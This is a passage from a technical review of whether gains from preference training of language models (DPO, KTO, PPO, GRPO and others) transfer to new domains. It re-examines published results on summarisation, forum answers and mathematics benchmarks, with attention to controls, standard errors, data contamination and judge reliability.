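| NLL term, in Iterative RPO | GSM8K, MATH or ARC | Test questions from the same dataset | No |
| DPO-Shift | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Capybara, MT-Bench | Other chat data only |
| Reward calibration | UltraFeedback | Knowledge, reasoning, science and mathematics | Yes |
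| SquaredPO | Reddit summaries | Reddit summaries, AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | Yes, but only chat |
| logits-SAM | HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries, UltraFeedback, unsafe prompts | The same kinds of task, and chat benchmarks | Other chat data only |

Yang and colleagues describe Capybara as out of distribution because it is a different collection from UltraFeedback, but both consist of general instructions and conversations. SquaredPO was tested on a larger shift, from writing summaries to answering chat questions, and matched DPO. Reward calibration was tested on the largest shift, from chat to science and mathematics. However, Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without calibration and didn't compare either to the model before preference training, so we can't tell from their results whether the chat data improved or harmed the model's mathematics.

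None of these five experiments trained a model on mathematics and then tested it on something else. Pang and colleagues reported gains in mathematics and science, but the science gains came from a separate model trained on science questions.

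## Testing preference-trained models outside their training domain

Testing a model before and after preference training can show that its performance on an outside task changed, but not whether the preferences themselves caused the change. Establishing the cause requires a control, as well as careful scoring and statistics.

### A sound test

The test needs at least three models: the starting checkpoint, the preference-trained model, and an SFT control. The control is the starting checkpoint trained with SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs, for the same number of steps. If a science score rises from 50 per cent to 54 after DPO and the control reaches 53, most of the gain comes from extra training on good answers, and the contrast with dispreferred answers adds about one point. Continued SFT came this close to online DPO in Pan and colleagues' GSM8K results.

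The developer should choose the test tasks before training. They should include at least one new dataset in the same subject, one new subject and one new kind of task, each further from the training domain than the last. Choosing the tasks afterwards makes it tempting to report only the ones that improved.

Every model has to be tested with the same prompt wording, sampling temperature, length limit and rule for finding the answer. For example, GSM8K's written solutions put the final answer after four hash signs. If the scoring program looks for the answer there and the trained model now writes it in bold, measured accuracy drops even though the model's arithmetic is as good as before. Recording how many answers the program could not read helps distinguish these formatting failures from wrong answers.

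If a judge model does the scoring, its version must stay fixed too. A reward model is a riskier choice because it can also fail outside its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can look successful on test data that resembles their training data and still fail on other preference datasets.

Evaluators should also check every test set for overlap with the training data, as the Tülu 3 developers did by searching for shared runs of eight tokens. It also helps to run the whole comparison on two sets of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, because any difference between those sets is noise.

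### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the difference between two models $A$ and $B$, the simplest formula is

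$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

This ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A paired analysis works with the difference on each question instead. If $b$ questions change from wrong to right after training and $c$ change from right to wrong, then to a very close approximation

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

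Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and 640 after, with 100 answers changing from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The two accuracies have standard errors of 1.55 and 1.52 points. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.17 points, so the 95% interval for the 4-point gain runs from −0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero. The paired standard error is 1.26 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. The paired analysis is more precise because the model tends to get the same questions right or wrong before and after training. Few papers publish results for each question, so readers usually have to use the unpaired formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

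These formulas assume independent questions. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, are not independent because they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller treated each problem as one cluster, the standard error for a real model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled. Mistakes of this kind may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

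Small tests are a particular problem in mathematics. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Sampling several answers to each problem reduces only the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In an example by Miller in which question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

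The standard error over questions also leaves out variation between training runs. Measuring this variation requires several runs with different random seeds, which change things such as the order of the data. Suppose five runs improve a score by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. The mean gain is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the standard error is 1.58/√5 = 0.71. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval from about 1 to 5. This interval accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions, so a careful study reports both sources of uncertainty.

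A claim that training did no harm needs a different check, because a small test can miss a large loss. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 2 points, and then see whether the whole confidence interval for the change in score lies above −2.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of preference methods under a change of domain. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT and five preference methods:

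- DPO.
- KTO, which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model.
- PPO and GRPO, each with a reward model trained on the preference pairs.

The summarisation test used Reddit posts as the source domain, with about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the target domain. GPT-5-nano compared each model's summary with a human-written reference, in random order. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano chose the model's summary. The generalisation gap is the source win rate minus the target win rate.

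The table gives the results when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data.

| Training | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | −1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
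| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 | 13.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 8.3 |

The labels on the two Llama DPO rows may be swapped, because the rows appear in the opposite order from the matching rows for KTO and ORPO. The paper reports a gap of 31.8 for DPO after SFT on Reddit and 46.9 for DPO without SFT (85.2 on Reddit and 38.3 on news). If the labels are swapped, DPO after SFT scored only 38.3 on news, hardly better than SFT alone. The paper's discussion also quotes a gap of 38.0 for KTO, but that figure comes from the run without SFT, and the gap for the run after SFT is 30.0.

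Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO do best in the source domain but transfer poorly, while PPO and GRPO hold up better. The gap between Reddit and news win rates is weak evidence for this. With the labels as printed, DPO, GRPO and PPO all have news win rates between 58.1 and 59.7 with Llama, so their gaps differ because their Reddit win rates do. PPO has a negative gap mainly because it did badly on Reddit, its training domain, where it finished 15 points below the SFT model it started from.

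Each gap is also between win rates from different comparisons, one against summaries by Reddit users and the other against news highlights. Llama already had a gap of 29.0 before any training, so most of DPO's gap of 31.8 may not come from DPO. The Transferability Index, which Huan and colleagues use for mathematics training, avoids this problem by comparing gains instead of final scores.

PPO, GRPO and DPO each improved on the Llama SFT model by 22 to 24 points on news, and KTO by 15, which is substantial transfer from Reddit. ORPO lost about a point. With OLMo, however, ORPO gained 15 points on news and none of the other four gained more than 4. The study reports no error bars or variation between seeds, so it cannot show whether the methods suit different models or some runs just went badly. Either way, it gives little reason to choose one method over another for transfer.

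The SFT data had a more consistent effect. When it included both Reddit and news summaries, DPO on the Reddit pairs reached 68.5 on news with Llama and 66.9 with OLMo. News is then no longer outside the model's training domain, but including it may be the better option for a developer who wants good results on news.

### From engineering to cooking questions

The second test used Reddit questions and answers from SHP, with AskEngineers as the source and AskCulinary as the target. The gaps were much smaller than in the first test. After SFT and preference training on the engineering data, they ranged from −7.1 to 5.3 across the five methods and two models. Karouzos and colleagues say the change of domain left helpfulness largely unaffected.

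A gap near zero can also mean that there was no gain to transfer. On the engineering questions themselves, no preference method improved Llama by more than 0.3 points over SFT. On cooking questions, the untrained Llama won 61.4 per cent of comparisons, and the five preference-trained versions won between 58.1 and 62.0 per cent.

The OLMo results are worse than the gaps suggest:

| OLMo training | Engineering | Cooking | Gap |
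|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 57.3 | 3.3 |
| SFT only | 61.3 | 64.4 | −3.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 57.5 | 2.7 |
| SFT, then KTO | 62.7 | 58.6 | 4.2 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 53.3 | 48.1 | 5.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 61.0 | 58.2 | 2.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.5 | 58.3 | 3.2 |

SFT on engineering answers raised the win rate on cooking by 7 points, and every preference method then removed most or all of that gain. If the table omitted the SFT row, DPO would seem to have left cooking answers unchanged.

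The judge's ratings may also fail to show when a model's answers become less suited to the forum. One user asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The answer from a Llama model trained only on engineering data was about how the vegetables keep fat from burning on the pan, while the answer from a model whose SFT stage included cooking answers was about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge treats both styles as helpful, so a confident, well-organised explanation may raise the win rate whether or not it suits the forum.

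They compared the judge with human annotators on 60 answers from each forum. The judge agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but after correction for chance, its agreement with them was only low to moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.22 and 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They did not repeat the check for news summaries, where the reported differences are largest.

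### Pseudo-labelling and its cost

Pseudo-labelling creates preference pairs for a domain that has none. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three responses to each prompt from the target domain. They paired each response with the original human one and labelled the model's response as preferred. They did this without judging the individual pairs, but when GPT-5-nano checked a sample of 200, it preferred the larger model's response in 96.5 per cent of news pairs and 97.5 per cent of cooking pairs.

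Training on the larger model's summaries produced by far the best results on news. Llama reached a win rate of 83.4 after SFT, and adding DPO lowered it to 78.5. With OLMo, DPO raised the win rate from 70.5 to 72.3. Most of the benefit therefore comes from imitating the larger model rather than from DPO. A tenth of the data worked about as well, giving Llama a win rate of 83.7 after SFT.

The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because pseudo-labelling trains the model for almost exactly the comparison used to test it. The training pairs mark the human summary as worse, and the test measures how often the same judge prefers the model's summary to a human one.

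It also made the summaries much more alike. To measure this, the researchers had each Llama model summarize each of 500 articles 16 times. They calculated semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

| Method | Reddit data only | Pseudo-labelled news data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
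| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Some loss of diversity is harmless here, because 16 accurate summaries of one article should have much the same content. The summaries also contradicted one another less often after pseudo-labelling. The DPO model's use of one template for unrelated articles is more worrying. Its summaries of pieces on food trends, tourism on Greek islands and the rules of football all covered what the article discusses, then what the author argues or describes, and then what else the article recommends. The diversity score can't detect this because it only compares summaries of the same article.

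PPO and GRPO kept more diversity with pseudo-labelled data, and GRPO still reached a win rate of 80.2 on news. This looks like the best compromise in the study for a developer who needs varied output. The result does not show that online RL preserves diversity in general, because PPO had the lowest diversity score when training used only Reddit data.

The revised study adds a test of whether safety carries over from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm. OpenAI's moderation tool rated 32.9 per cent of the untrained Llama's responses to the violence prompts as safe, compared with 95.5 per cent after KTO on pseudo-labelled data. The larger model had instructions to decline harmful requests and offer something useful instead, so the smaller one was again learning to imitate it on the kind of prompt used in the test.

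All of these results come from English data and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test covers only one direction of transfer, so the results don't show whether training on news summaries would help with Reddit posts. The study also includes no mathematics or coding tasks, and the researchers suggest that results may differ on tasks that depend on reasoning.

### Chat preferences and benchmark scores

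There is at least evidence about transfer in the opposite direction, from chat data to mathematics tests. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraChat, a set of chats, and then trained them on UltraFeedback with eleven preference methods. Their own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts $\beta$ during training. It lowers $\beta$ when the average scaled margin rises above a target of about 0.4, which keeps the pairs' weight in the gradient at about 0.4 instead of letting it shrink.

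They tested every model on six benchmarks. The table shows four of these benchmarks, with the Llama score first and the Qwen score second. MMLU is the original, easier version of MMLU-Pro, and R-DPO is a version of DPO that discourages long answers.

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.5 / 76.0 | 60.2 / 67.5 | 45.5 / 53.9 | 49.2 / 82.2 |
| DPO | 63.2 / 76.5 | 64.5 / 68.7 | 53.1 / 57.4 | 55.0 / 84.5 |
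| LSC-DPO | 63.0 / 76.5 | 65.3 / 68.5 | 52.6 / 57.5 | 54.0 / 84.5 |
| SimPO | 62.9 / 76.4 | 65.8 / 68.7 | 58.5 / 56.7 | 52.5 / 84.8 |
| R-DPO | 62.4 / 75.9 | 62.0 / 68.0 | 43.7 / 54.1 | 39.6 / 84.2 |
| ORPO | 62.8 / 75.8 | 55.3 / 66.4 | 47.7 / 53.8 | 44.4 / 67.5 |

Preference training hardly affected knowledge. All eleven methods left MMLU scores within one point of the SFT model's. Mathematics scores on GSM8K changed much more and usually rose. Seven of the eleven methods improved Llama's score, and nine improved Qwen's. But R-DPO lowered Llama's score by almost 10 points while raising Qwen's by 2, and ORPO lowered Qwen's by almost 15. The effect on mathematics therefore depends on both the method and the starting model.

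With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the unpaired formula gives an interval of 2.0 to 9.6 points for DPO's 5.8-point gain with Llama. The interval for the 2.3-point gain with Qwen is −0.6 to 5.1, which includes zero. The full tables contain 132 comparisons with an SFT model, and if training had no effect, about seven of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The largest changes are too big to explain this way, but many of the small ones could be noise.

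The GSM8K gains are also not purely transfer from chat to mathematics, because UltraFeedback contains some mathematics. The SFT model in the table is the starting point and had no further training on the preferred responses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of extra training on good answers.

TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because the original UltraFeedback includes some TruthfulQA questions. Unless someone removed them before training, the gains on that test are partly in-domain. With Llama, SimPO has the highest average across the six tests, 66.2 against 65.7 for DPO, but excluding TruthfulQA puts DPO ahead of SimPO by 68.2 to 67.7.

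Even results within the chat domain can depend on the judge. Qu and colleagues used Arena-Hard to rescore the models that SimPO's developers had released, with GPT-4.1 as judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. The SFT model scored 26.4, and all eight preference-trained models scored lower, including SimPO at 20.1 and DPO at 16.3. The ranking of the methods also differed substantially from earlier reports. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a developer who has to switch judges should also rescore the starting model.

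## Preference training on mathematics and its effect on other tasks

In *PORT*, Lahlou and colleagues trained a model on mathematics preference pairs and then tested it on other tasks, which few studies have done. The model improved in mathematics, but its gains on science questions and a letter puzzle were too small to distinguish from chance. Lahlou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the improvement transfers to those tasks.

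### Digit-corrupted and weak-model steps

GSM8K's training set has 7,473 problems, whose written solutions average 4.57 steps. Lahlou and colleagues turned each step into a separate example, 34,197 in all. Each prompt contains the problem and the steps so far, and the preferred response is the next step. They made the dispreferred step in two ways, shown here for the second step of the Natalia problem.

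| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Preferred | Natalia sold 48+24 = 72 clips altogether in April and May. |
| Dispreferred, digits changed | Natalia sold 25+98 = 12 clips altogether in April and May. |
| Dispreferred, from a weaker model | Natalia sold 24 clips in April. |

In digit corruption, the script changes only the digits in a step. It tries again if the result matches the original, and it skips steps without digits. A model can learn from these pairs to copy the right numbers from the problem and to calculate correctly, since a corrupted step such as "25+98 = 12" has both the wrong numbers and the wrong sum. It cannot learn from them whether a problem calls for addition or subtraction, because the operator never changes.

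In the other scheme, a weaker model such as Gemma-2B-it or Llama-7B writes the next step. Because weaker models are sometimes right, the researchers also randomised the digits in these steps in the runs behind the main results. With Llama-7B, this raised the trained model's GSM8K score from 54.5 to 56.1 per cent. The weaker model contributes different wording and sometimes a different choice of step.

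Training started from the base model Falcon2-11B, with three passes of SFT on the preferred steps followed by one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.2$. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The digit-corrupted pairs share almost all their words, but the study includes no likelihood curves, so it is unclear whether the preferred steps became less likely.

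### How large the gains are

The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. DPO used digit-corrupted pairs. The last two columns are calculated from these scores using the unpaired formula for the standard error.

| Test | Questions | Base | SFT | DPO | DPO minus base | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 54.66 | 55.43 | 58.91 | +4.3 | 0.5 to 8.0 |
| AQuA | 254 | 31.50 | 30.71 | 35.04 | +3.5 | −4.6 to 11.7 |
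| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 76.11 | 75.60 | 76.02 | −0.1 | −3.5 to 3.4 |
| LastLetterConcat | 150 (see below) | 16.67 | 17.34 | 18.67 | +2.0 | −6.6 to 10.6 |

Only the GSM8K interval excludes zero. The GSM8K gain of 56 questions is probably somewhat inflated, because Lahlou and colleagues chose $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of DPO passes using accuracy on the GSM8K test set. An appendix also gives 58.30 instead of 58.91 for what appears to be the same DPO set-up, a difference of eight questions.

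The AQuA gain is nine questions out of 254, slightly less than one standard error of the difference. Even a solid gain would show transfer only to a new dataset in the same subject.

A paired analysis could be more precise, but it might still not establish a gain. If DPO corrected 16 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, the net gain would be 9 answers and the paired interval would still include zero. Changes on that scale are likely, because AQuA has five options per question and the base model often seems to pick answers at random. If it solved some questions and picked at random on the rest, it would need to solve about 14 per cent of them to score 31.5 per cent, and more than half of its correct answers would be correct by chance.

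The study reports relative gains, which look larger than absolute ones. Its figure of 14.41 per cent for AQuA is close to the relative gain over the SFT model, while the relative gain over the base model is 11.2 per cent. The 18.73 per cent in the abstract is not evidence of transfer, because it comes from a different model that was trained on AQuA's own problems.

The LastLetterConcat scores are harder to interpret. The study describes a dataset of 500 examples, but a score of 16.67 per cent is impossible with 500 questions, because each question is worth 0.2 points. The three scores fit 25, 26 and 28 correct answers out of 150. In that case, the 12 per cent relative improvement is three more correct answers. Even with 500 questions, a gain of two points would be smaller than its standard error.

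Lahlou and colleagues also argue that SFT overfits to GSM8K, while DPO teaches reasoning skills that carry over to other tasks. They cite the AQuA score, which fell after three passes of SFT and rose after DPO. After a single pass of SFT, however, the model scored 33.46, answering five more questions correctly than the base model and only four fewer than the DPO model. The DPO model had also trained for longer than the SFT model it started from, and the study did not include a control model given the same extra training time with SFT.

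### More dispreferred steps and mixed sources

A script can corrupt the same step many times, so Lahlou and colleagues tried pairing each preferred step with three dispreferred ones. They also mixed the two schemes, and in one "iterative" run they used the model already trained with DPO in place of the weaker model. They trained all these models on GSM8K.

| Source of the dispreferred steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
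|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Digit corruption | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Digit corruption, three per step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Gemma-2B-it, three per step | 51.40 | 35.04 | 76.45 |
| Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Llama-7B, three per step | 54.51 | 29.58 | 76.19 |
| Iterative | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Llama-7B and digit corruption | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |
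| The same mixture, three times as many | 56.48 | 30.31 | 77.70 |

A different scheme does best on each test. Three digit-corrupted steps give the highest GSM8K score, and the largest mixture gives the highest ARC score. On AQuA, plain digit corruption ties for the highest score with three steps from Gemma-2B-it, a scheme that lowered the model's GSM8K score. If mathematics training built a general reasoning skill, one would expect the schemes that help most on GSM8K to help elsewhere too.

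The AQuA scores look much more like noise around a small effect. The nine DPO models average 32.2, 0.7 points above the base model. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is smaller than the 2.9-point standard error of a single AQuA score. Reporting only the best of several schemes for each test would make this noise look like a gain.

The ARC results are slightly stronger evidence of transfer. The best score is 1.6 points above the base model, again less than one standard error, but all nine DPO models beat the SFT model and seven beat the base. On average, the nine score 0.5 points above the base and 1.1 above the SFT model. Their results are not independent, because every model started from the same SFT checkpoint and answered the same questions. If that checkpoint scored a little low on ARC by chance, all nine would look better by comparison.

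Lahlou and colleagues suggest that varied sources of dispreferred steps help a model generalise. The two mixtures have the highest scores in the ARC column, which fits this suggestion, but the larger mixture scored below the base model on AQuA. The schemes with three steps per example also gave the model three times as many pairs to train on, so showing that variety helps would require a comparison with equal amounts of training.

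### A second model, a second dataset and other losses

Mathematics scores also improved with another base model, Mistral-7B, which scored 38.51 on GSM8K before training, 39.12 after SFT and 42.68 after DPO with digit-corrupted pairs. The overall gain of 55 questions is almost the same as Falcon2-11B's. When the pairs used steps from Llama-7B instead, Mistral scored 41.69. The study reports only GSM8K scores for Mistral, so all the evidence for transfer to other tasks comes from Falcon2-11B.

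The researchers then trained Falcon2-11B on AQuA instead of GSM8K. Training on digit-corrupted pairs raised its AQuA score from 31.50 to 37.40 and its GSM8K score from 54.66 to 57.70. The GSM8K gain of 3.0 points (interval −0.7 to 6.8) is better evidence of transfer between the two datasets than the original AQuA result, because GSM8K has five times as many test questions. Its ARC score rose by 0.8 points.

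On GSM8K, Lahlou and colleagues compared DPO with three other preference losses, using the same digit-corrupted pairs. DPO scored 58.91, IPO 56.40, ORPO 55.42 and KTO 54.59. They tuned each loss separately, but the best learning rate they found for ORPO was $10^{-8}$, 800 times smaller than DPO's. ORPO's score also matches the SFT model's to within rounding. The ORPO run may therefore have hardly changed the model, which would make the comparison uninformative about ORPO.

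Two further experiments on GSM8K varied the form of the training examples. DPO scored 57.01 when the preferred response contained all the remaining steps, compared with 58.30 when it contained only the next one. Putting three worked examples before every training prompt raised the SFT score slightly, to 55.95, but lowered the DPO score to 50.11, below the base model. The benefit of these pairs evidently depends on details of the prompt unrelated to arithmetic.

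The *PORT* results support a gain of about four points on GSM8K in two models, and they give reasonable but inconclusive evidence that gains carry over between GSM8K and AQuA. The training did no visible harm on science questions and may have raised scores by half a point. The letter puzzle results don't show whether the training helped or hurt.

### "Out-of-domain" tests that are also mathematics

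Many studies of preference training on mathematics report out-of-domain gains, but they often test only on other mathematics benchmarks. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025), by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, uses problems from OpenR1-Math-220k to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model when to use Python as a calculator and when to write a full program. Its out-of-domain tests are GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) treats GSM8K and MATH as in-domain and four other mathematics sets as out-of-domain.

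The choice of measure can exaggerate such gains further. The tool-use study's introduction describes a rise in problem-solving accuracy on AIME from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. According to the study's abstract and results table, these figures are the share of answers that contained executable code, before and after DPO. The share that contained code and were also correct rose from 6.6 to 26.7 per cent, or from two problems to eight. The original model scored zero on this measure only because it never wrote any code.

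A benchmark can also be out-of-domain in one study and in-domain in another. *PORT* used AQuA to test transfer, but AQuA is in-domain in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), by Xu, Yu and colleagues, who took some of their training problems from it.

These tests are still useful, because what a model learns can fail to transfer even within mathematics. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) proposes a method that rewards each step of a solution separately and compares it with ordinary DPO on five sets of word problems outside the training data. Two of the sets, GSM-IC2 and GSM-ICM, add irrelevant facts to the problems. The table shows the average score over the five sets for four models.

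| Model | DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| Second | 67.4 | 84.4 |
| Third | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| Fourth | 27.1 | 92.3 |

The fourth DPO model scored poorly on all five sets, between 23.5 and 30.1. These problems are easy, so a fault in the run or the answer format seems a more likely cause than a loss of mathematical ability. The first two models are more informative. Ordinary DPO penalizes every step of a wrong solution, including the correct ones, which may be why it did worse than a method that separates correct steps from incorrect ones.

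Average scores can hide large differences between mathematics benchmarks. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of right and wrong solutions and tested it on five competition-level sets. Ordinary DPO raised the average from 35.0 to 41.0. The MinervaMath score rose from 13.2 to 39.3, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 23.3 to 6.7, or from seven problems solved to two. Their own loss trains each pair on whichever change is lagging, the rise in the preferred response's likelihood or the fall in the dispreferred one's. The model trained with this loss averaged 46.7 and solved nine AIME problems.

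Other studies test only mathematics, so their results don't show whether the model became better or worse at anything else. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, built 30,000 pairs from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, at the level of whole solutions, single inferences and single calculations. Training on them improved Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH.

### New training for each domain

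In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) train separately for mathematics, code and causal reasoning using their method, CU-DPO, and report gains in all three. They say that this confirms generalisation beyond mathematics. Because each domain had its own training, the results show that the method works in several domains, but not that a model's skills transfer between them.

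CU-DPO is based on the idea that models often fail because they choose the wrong approach to a problem. For each of 450 mathematics problems, the model writes eight solutions, each using a different prompted strategy, such as working backwards from the goal or checking a candidate answer. A judge model scores each solution between 0 and 1. A sound argument with one arithmetic slip might get 0.5 and a hopeless attempt 0.2, whereas a right-or-wrong label would mark both as wrong.

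Training then has two phases. In the first, the model learns to prefer the best solution to each problem over each of the other seven. These 3,150 pairs teach it to choose a strategy. In the second, the model tries to repair its weak solutions without changing their strategy. This phase is designed mainly around pairing each repaired solution with its original, so that the model learns to carry out a strategy better.

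The causal reasoning test was α-NLI, in which a model reads two observations and picks the hypothesis that better explains how one led to the other. Mohsin and colleagues took 150 α-NLI problems for training and wrote six new strategies for them, such as asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. They built 750 strategy pairs and at least 600 more for the second phase. After training, DeepSeek-R1 8B scored 83.3 per cent on 150 held-out α-NLI problems, compared with 80.1 after ordinary DPO and 78.4 before training. This is an in-domain result, and the lead over DPO is about five questions.

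For code, they again replaced the strategies and the scoring. The four coding strategies include writing the tests first and splitting the task into small functions. The same model's score on HumanEval rose from 74.3 to 79.2 per cent. Neither result shows how the mathematics pairs affect coding or causal reasoning. Measuring that would require testing the mathematics-trained model on HumanEval and α-NLI with no further training.

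Mohsin and colleagues tested their seven mathematics-trained models on three new mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 8B improved from 69.8 to 72.3 on GSM8K, from 59.5 to 64.8 on MATH-500, and from 6.9 to 8.2 on U-MATH, the hardest of the three. Six of the seven models improved on GSM8K, but four got slightly worse on U-MATH. The paper also lists much larger gains on these benchmarks, such as from 48.3 to 62.7 on GSM8K. Those figures come from its evaluation of strategy selection and have different baselines, so they should not be read as gains in solving the problems.

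*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (2025) also tests its method on mathematics and code using separate pairs for each. It uses 10,795 mathematics pairs for mathematics and 10,564 pairs from LeetCode programming problems for code.

### Mathematics-trained models on other tasks

Very few studies report how training on mathematics preference pairs affects performance in other subjects. The method most similar to *PORT* is RISE, by Xu, Yu and colleagues, which also inserts errors into correct solutions. RISE has the model edit each step of its own correct solution instead of using a script. The model replaces, swaps or deletes about ten tokens to create a realistic mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing term. In the Natalia problem, it might leave the April clips out of the total, an error that inserting random digits would never produce.

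RISE combines these pairs with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. To guard against likelihood displacement, it adds an NLL term that applies only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 85.4 to 88.4 on GSM8K and from 52.2 to 59.9 on MATH. The model's score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems outside the training data, rose from 89.3 to 91.6. Results on competition problems were more mixed. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model improved from 45.7 to 49.4 on Odyssey-MATH, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60.4 to 60.0, and neither solved more AIME problems than before.

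Xu, Yu and colleagues also report that the reduction in errors extends to logical reasoning and code generation. This is plausible because programmers also leave out terms and substitute wrong values. But the result is weak evidence that planted errors cause transfer, since RISE also trains on sampled right and wrong solutions and, through the NLL term, directly on correct ones. On MATH, three reduced versions of RISE scored between 58.1 and 59.4, so most of the gain there did not depend on the full method.

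*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, provides evidence about chat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own right and wrong answers to NuminaMath problems, on chat prompts from WildChat, or on both. With training on mathematics alone, offline DPO raised the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 53.7, and methods that kept sampling new answers during training raised it to between 57.2 and 58.9.

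Training on both mathematics and chat gave better average results than training on either alone, which suggests that mathematics pairs do not supply everything that chat training does. More surprisingly, the mixture also did better on chat benchmarks than chat training alone, so the mathematics may have helped. But the improvement could also have come from more training, since the mixed run drew on 50,000 WildChat prompts and could last up to 15,000 steps, while the standard chat run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps.

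The clearest sign of an effect outside mathematics is that science and coding scores rose steadily in Lee and colleagues' Nemotron-8B experiments. Mathematics scores hardly moved, so better mathematics cannot explain these gains. The model may instead have learned more general habits from the stronger models, such as making each step follow from the last. If so, SFT on the preferred solutions alone might achieve much of the gain.

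## What other ways of training on mathematics show about transfer

Researchers who train a model on mathematics and then test it on other subjects mostly use SFT or RL instead of preference pairs. Huan and colleagues compared SFT and RL, first in existing models and then in a controlled experiment. Neither part included a model trained on preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about DPO. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, as SFT does, and it lowers the probability of worse answers, as RL does. The implications for DPO depend on which of these features explains the difference between SFT and RL.

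### The audit of existing models

Huan and colleagues tested over 20 openly available reasoning models on 12 benchmarks, four each for mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. They compared each model with the one it started from. For a group of $n$ benchmarks, the average relative gain is

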